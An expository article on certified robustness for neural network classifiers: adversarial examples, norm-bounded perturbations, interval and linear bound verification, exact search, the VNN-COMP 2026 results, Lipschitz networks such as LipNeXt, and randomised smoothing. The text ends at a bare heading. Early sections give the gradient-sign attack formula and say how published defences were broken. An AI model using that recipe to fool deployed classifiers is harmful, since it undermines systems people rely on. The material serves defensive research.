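# Certified robustness for neural networks: what randomised smoothing guarantees and whether certificates create false confidence

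## What is a robustness certificate?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one particular input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might receive a photograph as a long list of numbers and return "panda" or "stop sign". Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass the numbers through layers of adjustable weights, compute a score for each class, and return the class with the highest score. These networks do very well on ordinary photographs. Certificates are one response to the errors the networks make, often with high confidence, on photographs that someone has altered too slightly for any viewer to notice.

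### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong, usually in a way people hardly notice. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) reprint two well-known cases in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*. In one, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda leads a network to label it a gibbon. In the other, a few stickers on a stop sign can mislead a network, though any driver would still read the sign correctly.

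The panda comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and the recipe behind it is short. Training software already computes a gradient, which records how the network's error would change if each weight moved a little. The same calculation works on the input: for each pixel it gives the direction, brighter or darker, that raises the error. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in its harmful direction:

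η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error, θ the network's weights, x the image, y its correct label, and η the change added to the image. One network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks take hundreds or thousands of smaller steps.

### Measuring the size of a change

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do. If an attacker replaces the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon, the network is right to answer "gibbon". The perturbation set is the set of changes to an input that a guarantee covers. Researchers usually define it as every change δ whose norm, a measure of size, is at most some number ε. Most papers use one of two norms.

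- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values in the input.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

For an input of two numbers, the ℓ2 set is a disc around the input and the ℓ∞ set is a square. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in one pixel or spread thinly over many. Under ℓ∞, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε.

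Researchers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that, on this scale, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so the same ℓ2 change spread evenly over all of them moves each by about two thirds of one level. A common ℓ∞ limit is 0.031, or about 8 levels. Changing every number in that image by this amount produces an ℓ2 change of about 12. Radii in different norms therefore can't be compared by their figures alone, and a guarantee that omits its norm is close to meaningless.

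Neither norm captures what people mean by "looks the same". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Researchers adopted the norms because they give a precise problem on which to compare methods. The same paper notes that even this problem remains largely unsolved.

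### Why researchers wanted proofs

The early evidence for a defence was usually a list of attacks that had failed against it, but later attacks often succeeded. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the recent methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof, but their designers argued that they held up even against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the limits the designers had set for an attacker.

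Obfuscated gradients explain why the defences did so well in their original tests. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can stop them without removing the adversarial examples. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, in which the number of ones depended on the value. The row changes in jumps, so an attack has no slope to follow. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

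Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack covering a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

Two of the nine defences withstood the attacks. Both used forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 limit. But this is weak evidence of robustness, because it shows only that certain attacks failed to break the defences. A defender has to show that no successful attack exists, since an attacker needs only one.

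By 2020, designers had learned to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of how well AI agents break published defences, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world ones. Stronger models have since replaced the ones those agents ran on, such as Claude Opus 4, so the figure probably understates what agents can do today.

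Athalye and colleagues had left two ICLR 2018 papers out of their count because those papers offered proofs. One was *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, in whose abstract Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They bounded the harm that any attack within a stated class could do, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### The definition

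Write f for the classifier, x for an input, and B(x) for the set of all inputs that the permitted changes can produce from x. A certificate for f at x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

When B(x) contains everything closer to x than a distance r, r is the certified radius.

A two-class linear classifier illustrates the whole idea because its certificate has a one-line proof. Suppose the input is two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and the classifier returns class A when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive and class B otherwise. At x = (3, 4) the expression equals 20, so the answer is A. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so a change of ℓ2 length r can lower the expression by at most 5r. No change shorter than 20/5 = 4 can bring it to zero, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 4. Under ℓ∞, an attacker can change both inputs by the full r, which lowers the expression by up to 3r + 4r = 7r, so the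 certified radius is 20/7, or about 2.9. Both radii are exact, because a slightly larger change in the worst direction flips the answer.

A neural network has no such formula. In *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) define the task as finding the smallest margin between the score of the correct class and the score of each rival, over every input in the set. If the smallest margin is above zero for every rival, no permitted change alters the answer. Finding that margin exactly is NP-complete, so in practice the worst-case running time of the known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods instead compute a lower bound on the margin, which still proves robustness if it is above zero for every rival.

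### What a method promises

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it certifies every input that is robust. Either property is trivial to obtain alone, since a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Methods that solve the margin problem exactly have both properties, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had scaled them past networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Methods that rely on bounds are sound but not complete.

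When a complete method returns "not certified", an adversarial example exists within the radius. An incomplete method can also return "not certified" for a robust input, because its bound may be too loose to prove robustness.

Some guarantees also hold only with high probability. A deterministic certificate is calculated from the network's weights and is true if the method is sound. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over random noise, estimates from samples how often the network gives each answer, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Li and colleagues' definition requires a probabilistic method to withhold the certificate from any input that is not robust with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001 in most of their experiments, so each run had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius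 within which the classifier was not robust. At that setting, certifying 10,000 inputs would produce at most ten false certificates on average. When the samples do not settle which class is most common, the procedure abstains.

The term "exact" has different meanings in different papers. Cohen and colleagues use it for complete methods. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) uses it for deterministic methods, including some that are far from complete.

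### From one input to a test set

A certificate applies to a single input. To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers report its certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

| Input | True label | Classifier's answer | Certified radius | Counts at r = 0.5? | Counts at r = 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
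| 1 | cat | cat | 1.4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.7 | yes | no |
| 3 | frog | frog | 0.3 | no | no |
| 4 | ship | ship | none | no | no |
| 5 | truck | car | 1.6 | no | no |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%, since four of the five answers are right. Certified accuracy is 40% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 1.0, and it cannot rise as the radius grows. Input 4 may well be robust, but without a proof it does not count towards certified accuracy. Input 5 is a truck misclassified as "car". It has the largest certified radius, and its proof is valid because the classifier labels every image within 1.6 of it as "car".

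Published results have the same form. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push its test error above 35%. The network classified 95.8% of the unaltered digits correctly, and its certified accuracy was at least 65% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Making a network certifiably robust still tends to reduce its accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that the best certifiably robust models still have a worse balance between accuracy and robustness than models trained only to withstand attacks.

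Without the "True label" column, the table could still list the certified radii, because the proofs never used the labels, but we could no longer calculate certified accuracy. We could say only that three of the five inputs have certificates at radius 0.5, and nothing in the remaining columns would single out the truck. The true labels are always missing for a deployed classifier, since nobody would need it if the right answers were already known.

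Definitions in the literature tend to obscure the difference between a stable prediction and a correct one. Li and colleagues include the true label in their definition of verification, so certifying an input means proving that its prediction is both stable and correct. Cohen and colleagues require only that the prediction stay constant, and they use the label only when measuring accuracy. The two definitions agree on inputs that the classifier gets right, so a researcher with a labelled test set can safely switch between them. Cullen and colleagues object that researchers also do this when the true labels are unknown. They argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that changes the predicted class, whether or not that class was right. They imagine a useless classifier that gives every input the same class, with a constant estimated probability of 0.75, and show that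 every input would still receive a certificate.

They also worry that a developer who believes a model is "certifiably robust" may see no need for other protection. Whether that happens depends partly on developers, but first on what they can justifiably infer from a valid certificate for an unlabelled input.

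## How can robustness be proved from a network's weights?

The linear classifier in the previous section had a one-line proof because its score responds to a change in the input in the same way everywhere. A neural network's score responds differently in different places because its layers of weights alternate with nonlinear activation functions. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a linear function. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and a proof of robustness has to cover every pattern that occurs inside the perturbation set.

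A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods at work. Its input is a pair of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.7

A positive score means class A. At x = (0.5, 0.2), h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0.7, so the score is 0.3 and the answer is A. The task is to prove that the answer stays A under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1. This perturbation set is a square, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.

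### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range and does the network's arithmetic on the ranges.

1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and at most 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The score is at least 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.1 and at most 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.7.

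The lower bound is negative, so the method fails to certify the input, even though the square contains no adversarial example. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. The bound of −0.1 therefore combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₂ = 0.3, with the smallest h₂, which needs x₂ = 0.1, and no single input has both. In a deep network the same error recurs at every layer, and the ranges can soon become too wide to prove anything. The method's advantage is that it takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

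### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. Both ReLUs are on throughout the square, so

score = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 0.7 = 2x₁ − 0.7.

The two x₂ terms cancel. The smallest x₁ in the square is 0.4, so the lower bound is +0.1, which certifies the input. This calculation needed no relaxation, and the bound is exact.

The difficulty starts when a ReLU can be either on or off. Suppose the attacker may change each input by 0.2, and change the constant in the score from 0.7 to 0.5 so that the answer can still stay A. The input to the first ReLU, z = x₁ − x₂, now runs from −0.1 to 0.7. No single linear formula gives ReLU(z) over that range, but two straight lines can enclose it:

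αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.875z + 0.0875

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the score is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which can fall to −0.2 in the larger square, so the proof fails. With α = 1, the score is at least 2x₁ − 0.5, which never falls below 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

CROWN, the best-known method of this family, works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces the ReLUs with lines, until it has a linear function of the input that lies below the true score everywhere in the perturbation set. The minimum of that function is as easy to find as it was for the linear classifier. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the slopes of the lines that give the best bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP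 2026)*).

Tuning cannot close every gap. At z = 0, the upper line is at 0.0875, while the ReLU's output is 0. A large network may have thousands of undecided ReLUs, each with such a gap, and later layers can magnify the gaps. Linear relaxation is therefore sound but not complete.

### Exact search

A complete method has to settle the undecided ReLUs one way or the other. Mixed-integer programming does so by giving each of them a switch, a, that can only be 0 or 1. If z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), four inequalities force h to equal ReLU(z):

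h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These inequalities allow only h = z when a = 1, and only h = 0 when a = 0. The verifier passes them to a general-purpose optimiser, which searches for the lowest score. If a may also be a fraction, the inequalities weaken to the relaxation's upper line and its two extreme lower lines. All of the added difficulty therefore comes from requiring a to be a whole number.

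Satisfiability solvers reach the same answer by guessing systematically. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, guesses that certain ReLUs are on or off and checks whether any permitted input could produce both that pattern and a wrong answer. If none could, it records the guesses responsible and never tries that combination again.

The exponential worst case mentioned earlier arises because a question about a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a famously hard logic problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "p or q or not r". One of the competition's benchmarks consists of such encodings, each with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. The following construction fits that description.

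- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
- The clause "p or q or not r" becomes ReLU(r − p − q). For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
- Each variable p also gets the expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. It exposes any input that is neither true nor false.

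Some input makes all these expressions zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A program that could quickly decide whether any input in a box leads to a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The search for an adversarial example is also such a problem, since anyone can check a proposed example by running the network. A problem with both properties is called "NP-complete". This result concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the benchmark's encoded formulas, which had up to 100 variables each.

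Branch and bound is the main reason exact search works as often as it does. When a quickly computed bound is too loose to settle a problem, branch and bound divides the problem into smaller ones, on which the same bound is tighter. For the original square, interval arithmetic gave a bound of −0.1. The loss came from the range of x₂, and the bound equals 0.1 minus the width of that range. Cutting the range in half gives a bound of 0 for each half, which is still not enough. Cutting it into quarters gives +0.05 for each quarter, which completes the proof.

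Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, halving every range once would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes, so verifiers usually split on the ReLUs instead. In the enlarged square, only the first ReLU is undecided, which leaves two cases. If it is on, the score is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If it is off, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. In this case x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so the score is at least 2x₁ − 0.5, which is again at least 0.1. Without that condition on x₂, the lower bound over the whole square would be only −0.2. β-CROWN is an efficient way of building such conditions into the bounds.

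Once a case has a positive bound, the verifier can drop it without dividing it further, so it may examine only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ patterns. When a case fixes every ReLU, the network is linear and an exact answer is easy to compute. Given enough time, the search therefore ends in either a proof or an adversarial example.

### Certified training

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the program computes bounds, usually intervals, on the network's scores for each training image over its perturbation set. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error when the correct class is given its lower bound and every other class its upper bound.

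Within the original square, the two-neuron network's score is 2x₁ − 0.7. A smaller network with one unit, h = ReLU(x₁), and a score of 2h − 0.7 gives exactly the same answers there. For the smaller network, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = +0.1, which is exact because there are no x₂ terms to cancel. Training on interval bounds pushes a network towards weights like the smaller network's, for which even a loose method suffices. But outside the square, wherever x₂ is larger than x₁, the first network's score rises with x₂ and the smaller network's does not. A network that has to avoid cancellation can represent fewer useful functions, so it tends to lose accuracy.

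Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines the error on interval bounds with the error on adversarial examples. Two of them share an architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10, one to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 and the other up to 8/255. The first classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly and the second 57.2%, but the second was much easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of test images for the first and 1.3% for the second. Misclassified images need no proof, which explains part of the difference, but correct classifications fell by only about a third while timeouts fell by four fifths.

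Networks still need a strong verifier after certified training. Kaulen also trained a wider version of the 2/255 network. It was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of the test set. Timeouts lower certified accuracy, so such a network can look less robust than it is.

### What verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In July 2026 the organisers presented results for thirteen tools, which they had run on machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Each instance consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for an incorrect answer.

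The networks ranged from logic-puzzle networks with about 100 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) to VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million. Others issue collision warnings to aircraft, predict power flows in an electricity grid, or detect malware. A few were small vision transformers, which use the architecture behind today's language models to process images. The results of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, show that difficulty varied widely.

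| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
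| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Kaulen's certifiably trained networks | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 2,679 and 2,637. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

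One entry, Kaulen's SuperSimple, gives a rough measure of what branch and bound contributes. It is a baseline that runs a standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of branching, because the α,β-CROWN team supplied seven of the 24 benchmarks and, in several of them, had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

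The table also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every VGGNet-16 instance, though there were only 18 and some let the attacker change just a few pixels. It failed to settle 77 of the 200 transformer instances, although those networks are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers multiply computed values together, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. For ReLU networks, the difficulty depends heavily on how many units the perturbation leaves undecided. Relusplitter, a program used to create another benchmark, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, and this alone makes its properties harder to prove.

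A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the transformer benchmark, far more than α,β-CROWN, but for only 35 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The transformer benchmark's designers had discarded most images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that it may fail to reveal an unsound verifier. ACT's proofs may all be valid, but its score on this benchmark is weak evidence that they are, because a program that answered "robust" every time could have scored just as well.

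### Lipschitz margins

The methods so far start again with each new input. Lipschitz certification does most of the work once per network. A number K is a Lipschitz constant for the score f if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

No change shorter than |f(x)|/K can then bring the score to zero, so |f(x)|/K is a certified ℓ2 radius. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the margin between the top class and each rival. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) states the test as requiring every margin to exceed its own Lipschitz constant times the radius.

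To find K, developers usually multiply the constants of the layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant of a chain of functions is at most this product. A ReLU's constant is 1, and a weight layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen any vector. In the two-neuron network, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂), which lengthens every vector by a factor of √2. The output layer adds two numbers, and its constant is also √2. So K = √2 × 1 × √2 = 2, and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15.

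This radius happens to be exact, since lowering x₁ from 0.5 to 0.35 brings the score to zero. The corners of the ±0.1 square are 0.141 from its centre, so the disc of radius 0.15 contains the whole square, and the ℓ2 certificate also proves the original ℓ∞ claim. This doesn't carry over from two dimensions to photographs, where tiny changes to every pixel add up to a large ℓ2 change.

For most networks, the product of the layer constants is far higher than the network's true constant. For example, one layer might double its first input and halve its second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Thirty such pairs would also leave every input unchanged, but the product would exceed 10¹⁸ and the certified radius would be close to zero. The product is accurate only when each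 layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. A global constant must also hold for the steepest part of the network, even if that part is far from the input being certified.

In return, the test is fast. Murray certifies inputs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor and applies the test to a set of 500,000, whereas α,β-CROWN can run for 1,000 seconds on one image without reaching an answer. Calculating the constant takes some care because spectral norms have no exact formula that a computer can simply evaluate. Power iteration, a common technique, approaches the norm from below and can make the radius too large. Gram iteration approaches it from above, which keeps the certificate sound, although rounding errors can still undermine it.

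### LipNeXt

A network would avoid the looseness of the product if each layer stretched every direction equally. Orthogonal matrices have this property because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so any stack of them has constant 1. Researchers have built networks from such layers for years, but keeping the weights orthogonal during training took a lot of computation, and larger networks brought little benefit. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, SLL X-Large, with 1.1 billion parameters, did worse than BRONet, with 75 million, both on unaltered images and at every radius tested.

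*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changed both the training and the architecture. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to an orthogonal weight matrix, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix X by a small rotation, X ← X·exp(Δ), which keeps it orthogonal. The matrix exponential exp(Δ) is normally slow to compute, but in large networks each step is so small that the first few terms of its series, I + Δ + ½Δ², are a close approximation. For a rotation of 0.03 radians in two dimensions, the shortened series lengthens a vector by about one part in ten million. These errors would add up over thousands of steps, so the training program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

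The architecture has to preserve lengths as well. Image networks normally combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one layer of values across the image) preserves all distances only if the image wraps around at its edges and exactly one weight is non-zero, with a value of 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes the sign of its values, so LipNeXt uses plain shifts. Each block of the network performs the following steps.

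1. It adds learned numbers that mark each position in the image, since a shift with wrap-around carries no information about where the edges are.
2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel up, down, left or right, and reverses the mixing.
3. It applies a second orthogonal matrix and adds a constant to each channel.
4. It takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rest alone.

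The network uses the absolute value instead of the ReLU. Both have Lipschitz constant 1, but a ReLU erases all differences between negative inputs, so the true sensitivity of a ReLU network tends to fall below the bound. The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it loses much less. After the last block, the network takes each channel's ℓ2 norm over all positions, which also has constant 1.

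Almost all of LipNeXt's parameters are in the two square matrices of each block. With 32 blocks and matrices 4,096 numbers wide, the network has about 32 × 2 × 4,096², or 1.07 billion, parameters. Increasing the width to 5,792 raises the total to about 2.15 billion. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the smaller network took 8.9 minutes for each pass through ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is fast partly because its simple operations remain stable in the low-precision arithmetic that such processors handle fastest.

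LipNeXt did improve with size. In tests on 400 of ImageNet's classes, increasing the width of a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy rose too. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 blocks to 128 added almost nothing. The gains also depend on leaving out parts that other large networks rely on. LipNeXt has no attention, the central operation of transformers, because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound. A developer who wants a tight certificate of this kind has to design the network around it from the start.

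## How does randomised smoothing produce a guarantee?

Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from random noise added to the input. It uses only the class the network returns for each input, so the network can have any size and any architecture, including attention. LipNeXt, by contrast, gets its certificates from an architecture in which every layer has a known Lipschitz constant.

### The smoothed classifier

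Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. Add Gaussian noise to an input x, which means adding to each of its numbers an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then ask f to classify the noisy copy. Different noise can lead to different answers, so each class c has some probability of being the answer. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the highest probability:

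g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The answer for each noisy copy of x counts as one vote, and g returns the class that would win if all possible noisy copies were counted. The developer chooses a single σ for all inputs.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while certified radii are closer to 1. When an attacker changes x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the overlap, f gives a noisy image the same label whichever cloud it came from. This limits how much the votes can change, and the theorem below gives the limit.

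An ordinary network does badly on such noisy images because it wasn't trained on any. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on correctly labelled images with Gaussian noise of the same σ added. The theorem holds without this training, but the votes then tend to be split among classes or to favour a wrong one.

### From differential privacy to the theorem

Several researchers had used random noise as a defence before anyone proved that it worked. Cohen and colleagues credit the first proof to Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, who used ideas from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics from a database of people so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result. Lecuyer's group treated the image as the database and the attacker's change as the changed record.

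As a simplified example, suppose a small change to the image can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most 1.5. If class A has 80% of the votes and its rival 20%, A keeps at least 53% after the attack and the rival gets at most 30%, so the answer stays A. This proof is valid, but it uses a single factor for every possible outcome, which makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. Bai Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify.

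Let pA be the probability of the leading class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, about 84% of draws are below 1, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Nobody can calculate the true probabilities pA and pB for a neural network, but the theorem still holds if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB.

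With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

| Share of votes for the leading class | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | 0.5σ |
| 84% | σ |
| 97.7% | 2σ |
| 99.87% | 3σ |
| 99.997% | 4σ |

The radius grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity, but each further σ requires a much more lopsided vote than the last.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

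The proof for two classes uses only one fact about f, that it answers A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves the input to x + δ, g still answers A if f answers A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Nobody can check this directly for every δ. Cohen and colleagues instead look for the worst classifier that fits the known fact, and work out how long δ must be to change g's answer if f were that classifier.

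1. The worst classifier labels some noisy images B. Under the noise around x, those images can have a total probability of only 1 − pA. This is its allowance.
2. The attack changes how likely each noisy image z is. The ratio of its new density to its old one is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²). Where the ratio is 4, labelling images B uses up 1% of probability before the attack and takes 4% from A afterwards.
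3. The worst classifier therefore spends its allowance on the images with the highest ratios. The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. So the worst classifier draws a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and labels everything beyond it B and everything else A. Each side of such a boundary is a half-space.
4. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a simple bell curve with standard deviation σ. For A to receive exactly a share pA, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.
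5. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The third step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. In such a test, a statistician sets a limit on false alarms and, within that limit, accepts the alternative explanation for the observations that most favour it.

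Suppose σ is 0.5 and A has 97.7% of the votes. The boundary of the worst classifier is then 1.0, or 2σ, away from x. An attack of length 0.6 leaves 0.4, or 0.8σ, between the new centre and the boundary, so A still gets at least Φ(0.8), or 79%, of the votes. An attack of length 1.0 puts the centre on the boundary, where A's share can be as low as 50%, so A is no longer guaranteed to win.

With more than two classes, the proof uses two half-spaces. One gives the lowest share A can fall to, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). The other gives the highest share a rival can rise to, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

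### The same radius from a Lipschitz constant

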